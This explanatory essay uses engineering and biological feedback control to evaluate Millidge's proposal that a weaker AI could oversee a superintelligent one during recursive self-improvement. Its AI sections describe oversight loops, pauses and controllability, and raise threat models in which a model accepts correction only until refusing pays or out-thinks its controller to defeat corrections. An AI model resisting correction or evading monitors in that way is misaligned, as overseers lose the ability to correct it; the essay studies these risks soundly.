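# Weak controllers and strong systems: how simple feedback loops govern complex processes, and whether a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one

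## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a quantity, comparing it with a chosen value and acting to reduce the difference. Thermostats and cruise control in cars work this way. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online companion to a control textbook, describes the same method in aircraft flight control, chemical plants and much of biology. The controller is often much simpler than the thing it controls. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20°C without a model of how air moves through it.

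In February 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that something similar might hold for artificial intelligence. His post, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems, and alignment, which means that an AI acts on the values its makers intended. He expects people to build "relatively 'dumb' systems", possibly the best AI models of the near future, to oversee superintelligent ones, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks experience with control theory suggests that this is "far from impossible in practice". According to his blog, Millidge is cofounder and technical lead of the AI company Zyphra, and before that he spent a short time cofounding Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

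If he is right, nobody has to match a superintelligence to steer it, and one common reason for pessimism about alignment no longer holds.

### A thermostat, and the words for its parts

When a thermostat regulates the temperature of a living room in winter, the room is the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, and the thermostat is the controller. Whoever turns the dial to 20°C chooses the set-point. A thermometer inside the thermostat is the sensor, which measures the room's temperature, and the heater is the actuator, which changes it. If the thermometer reads 17°C, the error (set-point minus measured value) is 3 degrees, and the thermostat turns the heater on. Disturbances are influences on the temperature that the thermostat doesn't control, such as an open window, a cold night or dinner guests.

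Replacing the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning would make the control open-loop. According to a textbook published by Pearson, a feedback (or closed-loop) controller uses a measurement of the output it controls, and an open-loop controller does not. The timer works well as long as the weather is similar to that of the week it was set for, but it fails at the first cold snap because nothing measures the room's temperature.

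The same textbook uses "regulator" only for a system that holds an output steady against unknown disturbances, not for one that follows a moving target. Millidge wants a regulator that keeps an AI's values roughly where they are while its abilities grow.

A basic thermostat only switches the heater on and off. A finer controller computes how hard to push, and the most common formula for this is PID, short for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

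u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the error, u is the setting of the actuator, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. On the heater, the proportional term gives more heat the colder the room is. By itself it tends to leave the room a little below 20°C, because close to the set-point it supplies too little heat to replace what leaks out. The integral term adds up past error, so a small, persistent shortfall slowly raises the heat until the shortfall disappears. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the heat before the room overshoots. These three terms are the entire controller, which contains no description of walls, windows or air. FBSwiki warns that badly used feedback can make a system unstable, and that feedback can carry noise from the sensor into the system.

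### Millidge's argument

Millidge starts with an imaginary world in which space engineers have no notion of feedback. They try to reach Mars by launching at exactly the right angle and letting the rocket coast. Atmospheric turbulence and small fluctuations in thrust shift the angle slightly, and over the distance to Mars the error grows into a miss of millions of kilometres. Physicists in this world conclude that nobody can ever hit Mars on purpose, and Millidge says they are correct, given the method. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they carry sensors and thrusters, and the people flying them correct each deviation without having predicted it.

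Actual missions support his point, if anything more strongly than his story requires. According to NASA's *Mission Timeline*, navigators deliberately aimed the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's launch away from Mars so that the rocket's upper stage would not hit the planet. The first in-flight correction removed that offset and the launch errors. A smaller second correction removed the errors of the first and any others that had accumulated. The navigators had planned five corrections and used two.

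Millidge thinks much alignment theory resembles the imaginary launch, because developers have to load exactly the right values into an AI before self-improvement begins and then hope those values stay the same. He agrees with the pessimists that this approach is doomed. He proposes instead to test the AI after each round of improvement and nudge its values back if they have moved, before allowing the next round.

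One reason to expect such a loop to work is that feedback can correct for a poor start. The AI's initial values would need to be sensible but wouldn't have to be perfect, and Millidge thought that models of early 2025, such as Claude, perhaps already had sensible ones. He acknowledges that some starts are too bad to correct, like that of a rocket launched pointing at the ground.

Feedback can also work with a poor model of the system. Close to the set-point, even complicated dynamics are roughly linear, so a crude approximation gives roughly the right correction. These corrections keep the system close to the set-point, where the approximation holds, so a system that starts there can stay there, "almost by induction".

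Controllers are often far simpler than what they control. A PID controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, and running such a controller can take much less computing power than simulating the process it governs. Thermostats regulate temperature in all sorts of buildings, despite the complicated physics of heat. Millidge suggests, more speculatively, that hunger and thirst steer the behaviour of whole animals. He then extends the idea to weak AI systems controlling strong ones.

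The Mars flights are strong evidence that a controller can correct for a poor start, but weak evidence that it can work with a poor model, because the navigators have a superb one. NASA describes how the Perseverance team estimates the spacecraft's current and future position, then fires the thrusters precisely. The team can forecast the position because people understand orbital mechanics so well. One reader replied to the post that nobody knows the relevant physics of self-improvement, so nobody can plot the course to which a controller should return the AI. The thermostat is a better example of control with little knowledge, though a room is also far easier to control.

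The induction also has a gap, because it requires each round to change the AI only a little. Another reply pointed out that self-improvement makes finite changes and that the outcome may depend on capability thresholds, so a small change inside the system could produce a large change in its behavior.

A third reader thought that Millidge had misread the pessimists as fearing small errors that grow from round to round. In this reader's view, they fear that the first AI already has the wrong goals, and accepts correction only because it cannot yet work out what it would gain by refusing. A loop built to correct drift would not fix this, because the goals would have been wrong from the start. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because Millidge's plan starts with a model that is already well aligned and corrigible (willing to accept correction), and relies on that model to help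 its controller, or at least not to fight it.

He acknowledges what the loop still lacks. Its sensors would be evaluations (simulated tests of behaviour) and interpretability (the study of what a model's internal workings mean). People can in theory observe almost everything, since they will probably own the hardware and can read every number in the model, but they cannot yet interpret most of it. The loop's actuators would be further training or direct edits to the model's internals. These need not be precise, but they must push in a known direction. If turning up a dial marked "go left" sends the system right, the controller is "obviously doomed". Somebody also has to define the set-point in a form that a computer can use.

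One reader argued, about that last requirement, that if developers could reliably measure how far a model is from the aligned target, they could simply train the model toward it and would need none of control theory's techniques for working through limited actuators. The reader is right that the difficulty lies in getting a reliable measure. The argument is less convincing as a reason to drop the idea of feedback, because developers would still have to apply the measure after every round of training, which is a feedback loop.

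*SAHOO* (2026) is a small, early attempt to build the missing sensor. Its "Goal Drift Index" combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals into one measure of how far a self-improving system has moved from its goals. The paper reports that the method let quality improve on three types of benchmark task while alignment stayed stable. It leaves for later work whether the index would still work on a system that tries to fool it, which is the case that worries pessimists most.

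The other weakness Millidge discusses is delay. A long enough lag between a deviation and the response can make a controllable system uncontrollable. During the Perseverance mission, people on Earth could correct the spacecraft's course on the way to Mars, but it had to land on its own because the descent through the atmosphere takes about seven minutes and a radio signal needs more than eleven to reach Earth. For AI, Millidge proposes pausing the system after each round for as long as the tests take. Even without pauses, he expects rounds that involve retraining to last weeks or months, which leaves time for people to take part.

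### Four meanings of "weak"

"Dumb" in Millidge's sentence could refer to at least four ways in which a controller can be weaker than the system it controls. A controller's success despite one of these weaknesses is not evidence that a controller can succeed despite the others.

A controller can be weaker in the sense that it uses less computation. A PID controller performs a few arithmetic operations per measurement, while a simulation of the process might need millions. Millidge's engineering examples support this sense best.

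The controller can have less knowledge of the system. The thermostat's rule relies on one fact, that the heater warms the room, and uses no floor plan or weather forecast. The examples support this too, within limits that depend on the system.

A controller can be weak in the sense of having less physical force, but a thermostat is not weak in this sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a thermostat to explain the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a system in control must have enough capacity to counteract any disturbance from its environment. A heater that copes with mild weather but fails in a blizzard does not meet this condition, and neither does a powerful heater whose thermostat measures the temperature once a year. A Mars probe's small thrusters can meet it despite being much weaker than the launch rocket, because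 they only have to cancel small errors, and a slight push early in the voyage shifts the point of arrival a long way.

Finally, a controller can have less general ability than the system it controls, meaning it is worse at reasoning, planning and predicting what others will do. Neither a thermostat nor a controller that balances a pole on a cart is an example of this, because a room and a pole have no such ability.

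In the AI question, "weak" means having less general ability. A weaker AI overseeing a superintelligent one may well have the advantage in force, if it can cut the power, and its owners could also give it more computation. But it lacks the ability to follow what the stronger system is doing and predict what it will do next. Among Millidge's examples, only hunger and thirst come close to this situation, because an animal plans, and he calls that example speculative and not entirely foolproof. The argument from thermostats to superintelligence therefore changes the meaning of "weak". His conclusion may still be true, but the engineering record alone cannot establish it.

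### Judging, training and restraining

An overseer is a person or AI that judges, trains or restrains another AI. These jobs ask for different things.

Judging means deciding whether an answer, a program or a plan is good. In the living room, the thermometer does this without producing any heat itself. Training means turning such judgements into changes in the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, developers reward a model for the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The overseer's mistakes do more damage in training than in judging a single answer, because a mistake that recurs throughout training teaches the model to repeat it.

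To restrain an AI is to limit what it can do, whatever its values are, by denying it a tool, blocking an action, pausing it or shutting it down. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) sharply distinguishes this from alignment. A model may follow people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal, so the paper argues that developers should treat the ability to halt, constrain or redirect a system as a separate safety goal. It concedes that a clumsy control layer can make a useful system brittle or overcautious, and that someone must decide who has the authority to interrupt.

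Millidge's loop contains all three jobs, in the form of evaluations, retraining and pauses, but he does not ask how much ability each one takes, and the amounts could differ widely. An overseer that judges a long mathematical proof has to follow it or have some other way of checking it. To stop the machine that wrote the proof, an overseer has to recognise danger in time and have a working switch, but it may not need to understand the proof. So an AI that is too weak to grade a stronger model's work could still be able to stop that model.

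Having the switch is not quite enough, though. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, using the example of a powerful heater configured never to run at full power. A company that would never bring itself to use its off switch is in much the same position. Chin and colleagues also distinguish whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it. A thermostat pursues 20°C but did not choose that temperature. A weak AI overseer would be in the thermostat's position, so people would have to rely on it both to hold the stronger AI to the target and to keep to the target they gave it.

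### What to ask of a proposed controller

The opposing intuition is that a system able to out-think its controller can predict what the controller will measure and how it will respond, and can then prevent the correction or make it fail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025).

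Neither the thermostat nor the baby settles the matter for a particular design. Someone judging a proposed controller has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. What quantity should the controller hold steady, at what set-point, and is its job to judge, to train or to restrain?
2. How much must it know about the system, beyond the direction in which each actuator pushes?
3. Can it measure, decide and act before a deviation outgrows the force it has available?
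4. Does its sensor report the quantity that matters, or a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can come apart from the real thing?
5. Will the system work against the controller, and would anyone be able to tell?
6. If the controller is a weaker AI, how large a gap in capability have experiments tested, and what help did the weaker side have?
7. What takes over when the controller fails?

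## Two working cases: a thermostat and a pole balanced on a cart

Left alone, a heated room cools to the temperature outside. A pole standing on end tips over, and it falls faster the further it tips. Simple feedback rules can control both. The arithmetic is short enough to do in full, and it shows that the running controller contains very little but depends on many decisions its designer made before switching it on.

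### The thermostat in numbers

Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the living room loses 200 W of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 4,000 W. Suppose the heater can supply up to 8,000 W, and warming the air, furniture and inner walls together by one degree takes about a million joules.

The cheapest kind of thermostat turns the heater fully on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when it reaches 20.5 °C. With the heater on, the room gains 4,000 W more than it loses and warms by a degree in about four minutes. With the heater off, it cools by a degree in about the same time. So the heater runs half the time and supplies 4,000 W on average, although nobody calculated that figure. If the air outside warms to 10 °C, the room loses only 2,000 W, and the same two switching points keep the heater on a quarter of the time. The drawback is that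 the temperature constantly rises and falls.

Proportional control gets rid of the cycling. Say the heater gives 1,000 W for each degree below 20 °C. The room settles at the temperature T where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

1,000 × (20 − T) = 200 × T, so T = 16.7 °C

The room settles 3.3 degrees too cold, with the heater giving 3,333 W. A stronger response would shrink the gap. At 10,000 W per degree, the room would settle at 19.6 °C. Some shortfall always remains, and a very strong response causes other problems if the thermometer lags behind the air temperature.

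Early users of proportional control noticed the shortfall, and Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* describes their first remedy: they added a constant called "reset" to the controller's output and adjusted it by hand. When it is freezing outside, a constant of 4,000 W brings the living room to exactly 20 °C. Once the outside air reaches 10 °C, the same constant overheats the room to 21.7 °C, and somebody has to change it.

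Integral action makes that adjustment automatically. The controller keeps its proportional rule and adds a second supply of heat that starts at zero. This second supply rises by 12 W for every minute the room is one degree too cold and falls by 12 W for every minute it is one degree too warm. Starting from 16.7 °C, the room reaches 18.0 °C after an hour, 19.0 °C after two hours and 19.8 °C after four. Once the room settles at its target temperature, the proportional part gives no heat and the second supply gives 4,000 W.

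This works because the accumulated part stops changing only when the error is zero. If the room settles at all, it must therefore settle at 20 °C, whatever the walls are made of and whatever the weather is doing. The same two gains give these results in four situations:

| Situation | Proportional control alone settles at | With integral action, the room settles at | Heat from the accumulated part |
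|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C outside | 16.7 °C | 20 °C | 4,000 W |
| 10 °C outside | 18.3 °C | 20 °C | 2,000 W |
| −10 °C outside | 15.0 °C | 20 °C | 6,000 W |
| 0 °C outside, open window (300 W lost per degree) | 15.4 °C | 20 °C | 6,000 W |

The last two rows need the same 6,000 W for different reasons, one a cold night and the other an open window. The controller cannot distinguish them and doesn't need to, because its single stored number, perhaps a very small model of the room, accounts for both. The Stanford course notes *Integral action* state that, in general, integral action leaves no steady error, and add that industry widely uses controllers with just these two terms.

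### Steam engines and their governors

James Watt's governor for steam engines works much like the proportional heater. When the engine speeds up, spinning arms swing outwards and narrow the opening of the steam valve. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, pointed out that a device of this sort leaves a lasting error. An engine whose regulator simply adds resistance in proportion to its excess speed settles at

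V + (P − R) / F

where V is the intended speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the regulator's response. The extra speed shrinks as F grows but never vanishes, just like the shortfall in the room.

Maxwell called such devices "moderators". He kept the word "governor" for a machine whose correction keeps growing while the speed is too high and reverses when the speed is too low. Within its working limits, that machine returns to its normal speed whatever the driving power. In modern terms, according to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, a moderator is proportional, and a governor has an integral term as well. Maxwell's colleague Fleeming Jenkin had built a true governor. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, they needed it to control a spinning coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance.

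Jenkin's machine had adjustments that made its response stronger. Turning them up made the correction faster and faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell explained why. After a disturbance, the error in a machine's speed can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing back and forth ever more widely, or swing back and forth ever less. Only the shrinking kinds will do. For Jenkin's governor he found that the error shrinks when

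(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the machine, B the inertia of the governor's moving piece, Y the friction on that piece, F its response to the engine's speed, and G how much it brakes the engine for each unit it moves. Raising G makes the governor more powerful, but raising it far enough without changing anything else breaks the inequality. Maxwell's remedy was to raise Y by hanging a weight from the moving piece in a thick liquid.

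Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally attended to the motion they had designed and generally ignored the others. This was not always disastrous. For one governor that combined two designs, he found conditions necessary for stability but couldn't show that they were sufficient, yet he noted that it had already been built and used. Watt had died in 1819, nearly fifty years before the paper. So engineers had useful controllers long before anyone had a theory of them, and they could find the limits by exceeding them. Doing so did little harm, since a jerking shaft is easy to see and an engineer can turn the adjustment down again.

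### Balancing a pole

A room forgives a slow or lazy controller, and an upright pole does not. Take a weightless rod 1 m long, with a small heavy ball at the top and a pivot at the bottom, and let the controller set the pivot's sideways acceleration directly. (A real cart has its own mass and a motor with limits, which makes the sums longer.) Newton's laws give

l · θ″ = g · sin θ − a · cos θ

where l is the length of the rod, θ the tilt from vertical in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), θ″ the acceleration of the tilt, g the 9.81 m/s² of gravity, and a the acceleration of the pivot towards the side on which the pole leans. Gravity pulls the ball over, and moving the pivot in underneath it brings the pole back up. The ball's mass has cancelled out.

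For small tilts, sin θ is almost equal to θ and cos θ is almost 1, which leaves

l · θ″ = g · θ − a

If the pivot stays still, a is zero and the tilt's acceleration is proportional to the tilt. The tilt then grows exponentially at the rate √(g/l), which is about 3.13 per second for a 1 m rod, so it doubles every 0.22 seconds (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3.13). The tilt of a pole released at rest grows more slowly at first, but a pole released 1 degree off vertical still leans by about 11 degrees after one second.

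Now let the controller measure the tilt and the speed of tilting, θ′, and set the pivot's acceleration by this rule:

a = 13.8 · θ + 4 · θ′

Putting the rule into the equation for a 1 m rod gives

θ″ = 9.8 · θ − 13.8 · θ − 4 · θ′ = −4 · θ − 4 · θ′

The sign in front of θ has changed from plus to minus. The tilt now behaves like a weight on a spring with a good damper, and the pole returns to upright without swinging past it. A pole that starts 5 degrees from upright is 2 degrees off after one second, half a degree after two and a tenth of a degree after three.

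In the PID formula, 13.8 is the proportional gain and 4 is the derivative gain. Neither has to be exact. In this idealised model, any gain on the angle above 9.8 overcomes gravity, and any positive gain on the speed of tilting makes the swings die out. With no gain on speed, the pole would rock from side to side forever, about once every three seconds. The values 13.8 and 4 come from choosing a decay rate of 2 per second for the error and solving for the gains that produce it.

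There is still a problem. The rule says nothing about where the cart is. After correcting a 5 degree tilt, the cart is still rolling at 0.86 m/s under a perfectly upright pole, and on a real track it soon reaches the end. Two more measurements fix this, the cart's distance x from its starting point and its speed x′:

a = 13.8 · θ + 4 · θ′ + 0.05 · x + 0.3 · x′

After the same 5 degree start, the cart now rolls out about 1.2 m, turns round, and is within about 20 cm of where it began after ten seconds. Most people would get the sign of the new gains wrong. When the cart is too far to the right, the rule pushes it slightly further right. That tips the pole to the left, and the much larger gains on the pole then move the cart left to catch it. Pushing the cart straight back towards the middle would make the system unstable. Even with physics this simple, it takes some care to meet Millidge's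 requirement that an actuator must push in a known direction.

The rule is linear, which means it multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds the results. It works because the pole's behavior is also nearly linear when the pole is nearly upright. At 10 degrees, θ exceeds sin θ by about half a percent. At 60 degrees, it exceeds sin θ by about a fifth, and the pivot's push has only half the effect it has when the pole is upright, because cos 60° is 0.5. If the pole starts at rest at more than about 52 degrees, the two-gain rule can't recover it, even if the cart can accelerate as hard as the rule requires. A cart with a limited motor fails at a smaller angle. Past horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the same push drives the pole further down.

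Millidge's near-induction is that control keeps the system in the region where control works. This applies to the pole only when it is already inside that range. Something other than the control rule has to bring the pole near upright first.

### Learning the rule from failures

A controller can learn to balance the pole without anyone deriving the gains from Newton's laws. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, built a program from two simple adaptive units that learned to balance a simulated pole from experience. At each step the program could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only feedback was a signal when the pole had fallen too far or the cart had hit the end of its track. One unit learned which way to push, and the other learned to predict failure so that the first could learn from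 a worsening position before a failure occurred.

Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, summarise how this and several other early programs performed. BOXES, an older program by Michie and Chambers, balanced the pole for 72,000 time steps after 600 trials. The program by Barto and colleagues balanced it for over 60,000 steps within 100 trials. When Rosen and colleagues ran their own simulations, the unit that chooses pushes kept the pole balanced for an average of 1,578 steps after 100 trials alone, and 131,297 with the failure-predicting unit's help.

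The designers of these learners had divided the possible positions and speeds into a modest number of ranges, so a program only had to find one good push for each combination. When Anderson later tried a learning network without well-chosen ranges, it needed about 10,000 trials on average to balance the pole for 7,000 steps. A program by Connell and Utgoff learned the task in 16 trials, but Rosen and colleagues note that its way of representing knowledge had information about the system built in. The tests differed in length and detail, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but it is fairly clear that the pole fell more often when the designers built in less knowledge.

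### Simulated robots that run on a table of numbers

A linear controller needs four gains to balance a pole on a cart. Linear controllers have also been tried on the much harder problem of making simulated robots walk, for which researchers in 2018 mostly used neural networks. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) instead used static linear policies, which multiplied the robot's current state by a fixed table of numbers to get its action, without memory or a neural network.

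Their search for the numbers was nearly as crude. It starts with every entry in the table at zero. It then tries small random changes, both adding and subtracting each one, runs the simulated robot with each version, and moves the table towards the versions that scored better. On six standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, from a swimmer to a humanoid, the method found linear policies with high scores. On most of them, it needed about as little experience as the more elaborate methods of the time. For the humanoid, its best policies scored over 11,500, the highest reward reported until then, and it used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method.

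This is strong evidence that a very simple rule can drive a complicated body. In the main comparison, the better versions of the method needed 100 runs to find a rule for the swimmer, about 2,000 for a one-legged hopper and 142,600 for the humanoid. When Mania and colleagues repeated the search from 100 random starting points, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots, but only 20% on a two-legged walker.

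The search found no working policy for the humanoid until the researchers rescaled its measurements to comparable sizes. During training, they also removed the standard reward's bonus for every moment the robot stayed up, because the bonus led the search to policies that made robots stand still for a thousand steps. Some of the humanoids that did learn to move hopped on one leg, walked backwards or travelled in a swirling motion.

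A few months later, Recht himself wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting approximations in the simulator than about learning reasonable ways to walk. If so, the linear policies show that the simulated task was easier than people had thought, but they show less about controlling a real body.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) later used a similar search to train linear policies to imitate demonstrations. The policies did reasonably well on several of the simulated robots, but on the four-legged "Ant" and the humanoid they were not competitive within a reasonable training time. This doesn't refute the 2018 result, because imitation is a different problem from maximising a known reward. It does suggest that even when a good simple controller exists, whether search can find it depends a good deal on the feedback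 the search gets.

### Who chose the numbers

A simple controller can result from a complicated design process. The finished thermostat needs only two gains and one stored number, but somebody had to decide to measure air temperature, place the thermometer where it would get a fair reading, pick the gains and buy a heater large enough for a cold night. For the pole, somebody had to work out that four measurements are enough, get the awkward sign right and keep the pole near upright. None of this work is visible in the running controller, which is why it looks so capable for its size.

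Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society*, describes a 100-ton radio telescope dish that follows a star because a small computer keeps correcting its position. The loop deals with gusts of wind that nobody forecast, and it tolerates cheaply made parts. But Stevens leaves the engineer to choose the amplification and delay around the loop, since a bad combination produces a growing oscillation that could destroy the system. Bernhardsson and Åström write the PID formula on one line, then list what a working version also has to handle, including noisy measurements, limits on the actuator, and an integral term that keeps accumulating after the actuator reaches its limit. Even choosing a single gain can depend on looking at the results. *Integral action* compares the error curves for four settings of the integral gain in one example, from 0 to 8, and suggests that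 "maybe" 2 is about right.

There seem to be two ways to get the numbers, and most real designs combine them. Someone who understands the system well enough can calculate them, as with the pole. Or a person or program can search for them by trying settings and seeing what fails, as with Jenkin's governor and the humanoid. Searching takes much less understanding, but the failures must be visible and easy to recover from. A simulated humanoid can fall over tens of thousands of times without anyone having to reset it by hand.

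Millidge observes that controllers are often much simpler than what they control. These cases support that observation, which is about controllers that are already running, but not the further idea that people could set up a weak AI to control a superintelligent one without either understanding the stronger system or being able to fail with it many times. Millidge doesn't claim that they could, and he recommends trying the approach first on less powerful systems and on toy models of self-improvement, which would serve as the simulator.

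The pole example gives that plan some support. The two gains worked out above for a 1 m pole will also balance a 2 m pole, a little more slowly, because the longer pole obeys an equation of the same form. Practice on a small system carries over when the large one differs from it only in size. But a search can also fit the quirks of the practice system, as Recht suspected had happened with the simulated robots. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligent AI would differ from today's models the way a long pole differs from a short one, or the way a pole past horizontal differs from one near upright.

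## Two more working cases: the body's chemistry and the appetites

Natural selection set the gains of the body's feedback controllers by trial and error rather than calculation, and organisms with poor settings tended to die. Some of these controllers keep blood chemistry within narrow limits. Others, such as hunger, act on a brain that learns and plans, so they most closely resemble Millidge's weak controller.

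### Homeostasis

In the 1850s the French physiologist Claude Bernard proposed that animals can live freely in a changing world only because conditions inside their bodies stay nearly constant. Other scientists largely ignored the idea for fifty years. According to Billman's *Homeostasis* (2020), this was partly because nobody could yet measure those conditions. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later took up the idea and named it homeostasis. He chose a Greek root meaning "similar" rather than "same" because temperature and blood sugar vary a little in a healthy body.

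*Systems Biology* quotes one of Cannon's principles, which describes negative feedback: when a state stays steady, any drift away from it brings a stronger response from whatever resists the drift. Cannon thought disease could follow when a regulator stopped working or when a disturbance was too large for a healthy regulator to correct.

Billman cautions that several loops usually act on the same quantity, rather than one thermostat for each, so the body can survive the loss of one loop. Higher centres in the brain can also shift the range that the loops maintain. This makes the body a less pure example of simple control than a heated living room.

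### Blood sugar, diabetes and fever

When a meal raises blood glucose, the pancreas releases insulin, a hormone that makes tissues take up glucose. When blood glucose falls too low, the pancreas releases glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose into the blood.

Ng, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *A parsimonious model of blood glucose homeostasis*, reduce all of this to something close to the PID formula without its derivative term. For glucose above the set-point, their model is:

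e′ = F − A3 − u · (e + s)

u = A1 · e + A2 · (average of recent e)

Here s is the set-point, between 4.0 and 5.9 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood, e is the excess above it, and e′ is how fast the excess changes. F is the glucose arriving from food, A3 is the small amount a resting body burns, and u is the combined effect of all the hormones involved. The average gives the most weight to the last few minutes, and the weight fades over roughly 17 to 41 minutes. Ng and colleagues fitted this model to readings from glucose monitors that healthy people wore for two weeks or more. They adjusted three numbers (A1, A2 and the speed of fading), whereas comprehensive models of the same process can have over a hundred to adjust. The three numbers had consistent distributions across the groups of people.

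Because old errors fade from its memory, this controller is not a true integrator, and a steady disturbance leaves a steady error. Suppose A1 and A2 add up to 0.04, the set-point is 5, and a drip supplies 0.1 millimoles per litre each minute beyond what the resting body burns. Glucose settles at about 5.5, where the error e satisfies 0.04 · e · (e + 5) = 0.1. A healthy person rarely notices this flaw, because meals disturb glucose only temporarily.

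The loop fails in type 1 diabetes, when the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. These cells also measure glucose, so the loop loses both its actuator and a sensor. A person can do the cells' job by reading a meter and injecting insulin, and some automatic pumps do it with a version of the PID formula.

Type 2 diabetes usually begins when the tissues become less sensitive to the insulin that reaches them. If the 0.04 in the example falls to 0.01, glucose settles at 6.5 instead of 5.5. The pancreas can often compensate for years by releasing more insulin. This keeps people well, but it also means their glucose may look normal while the loop deteriorates.

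In a fever, every part of the loop works, but the set-point has moved. Chemical signals from the immune system make the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulate body temperature towards perhaps 39°C instead of 37°C. Someone whose temperature is still 37°C then shivers and reaches for a blanket. The loop corrects the error it measures but cannot detect that its set-point has changed. Fever often helps to fight infection, so this change is usually the higher control Billman describes rather than a fault. But a controller would correct just as strongly towards a wrong set-point.

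It is not always clear whether the body stores a target at all. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood glucose and calcium have set-points, and proposes another model of homeostasis. Opposing processes can balance at a steady level that isn't stored anywhere as a target, as happened in the living room under proportional control.

### How a bacterium returns to normal

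The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by alternating between straight swims and tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the nutrient concentration rises, it tumbles less and so keeps going the same way. Over a few minutes its tumbling returns to the usual rate, even though the extra food is still there. This reset allows it to respond to the next rise.

*Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes how the cell does this. It adds up the difference between its current tendency to tumble and its normal one, and stores the total as methyl groups (small chemical tags) attached to the receptors that detect food. A simplified equation shows why that works:

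m′ = r − b · A

Here m is the number of tags, A is the receptor activity that makes the cell tumble, and r and b are constants. One enzyme adds tags at the steady rate r, and another removes them at the rate b · A. Tags raise activity and food lowers it. When food arrives, activity drops, removal slows, and tags build up until activity returns to r/b, where removal again matches addition. This level is the same however much food there is.

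Earlier researchers had found that the return to normal stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically, which was surprising because the mechanism seemed to need careful tuning. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the leading model of the process has integral feedback built in. The paper also argued that any system needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly and robustly. In real cells the return is close but not exact, and it fails when food saturates the receptors.

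Dairy cows have a comparable loop for calcium, which they lose in large amounts in their milk. Quanta Magazine's *Math Reveals the Secrets of Cells' Feedback Circuitry* (2019) describes how the control theorist Mustafa Khammash looked for an integrator in cows because their calcium always recovered. He and his student Hana El-Samad identified two molecules, parathyroid hormone and a form of vitamin D. When calcium falls, the hormone rises and draws calcium out of the bones, which is the proportional part. The hormone also speeds up production of the vitamin D, which makes the gut absorb more calcium, and this is the integral part. Some older cows still develop milk fever, a severe calcium deficiency, when they produce milk.

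### An integrator made of two molecules

Computing an error means subtracting, and a cell cannot have a negative number of molecules. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, get round this with two kinds of molecule, Z1 and Z2, that destroy each other. To hold a protein X at a chosen level, the controller needs four reactions:

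- The cell makes Z1 at a constant rate μ, which helps to set the target.
- It makes Z2 at the rate θ · X, so more X means more Z2.
- When a Z1 meets a Z2, both disappear.
- Z1 makes the cell produce more X, directly or through other steps.

Averaged over many cells, the two amounts change like this:

change in Z1 = μ − (rate of mutual destruction)

change in Z2 = θ · X − (rate of mutual destruction)

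Each act of destruction removes one of each molecule, so it cancels when the second line is subtracted from the first:

change in (Z1 − Z2) = μ − θ · X

If the averages settle, the left side is zero, and X must equal μ/θ, which does not depend on the rest of the cell. The difference between Z1 and Z2 is the running total of past errors, multiplied by θ. Briat and colleagues simulated 8,000 cells with a target of three molecules of X, then doubled the rate at which the cells produced it. The average returned to three with this controller, but not with one that lacked integral action.

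For a broad class of networks, they proved that this works however strong or weak the controller's own reactions are, as long as X responds to the controller's push, the target is within reach, and the network settles down by itself when nothing controls it. The last condition matters because this controller can only add molecules, so it could regulate a stable system like a heated room but not an unstable one like an upright pole.

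The result also concerns averages, while individual cells keep fluctuating. The fluctuations help because they ensure that the average always settles, whereas the same circuit without randomness can oscillate forever at some settings.

Khammash's laboratory spent three years on a different design before trying this one. In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation* (2019), Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues built the circuit in living *E. coli* from two proteins that bind and disable each other. They then switched on an enzyme that breaks down the regulated protein. The protein's level barely changed in cells with feedback, but in most conditions it fell by more than 40% in cells without it. Another version of the circuit kept cells growing at the same rate after the temperature dropped from 37°C to 30°C.

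The working controller adapted perfectly to the enzyme only within about a three-fold range of output. Real cells limit how much protein a gene can make and dilute the controller's molecules as they grow and divide. Aoki and colleagues also proved that every controller that adapts perfectly in a noisy cell must contain two molecules that cancel each other out.

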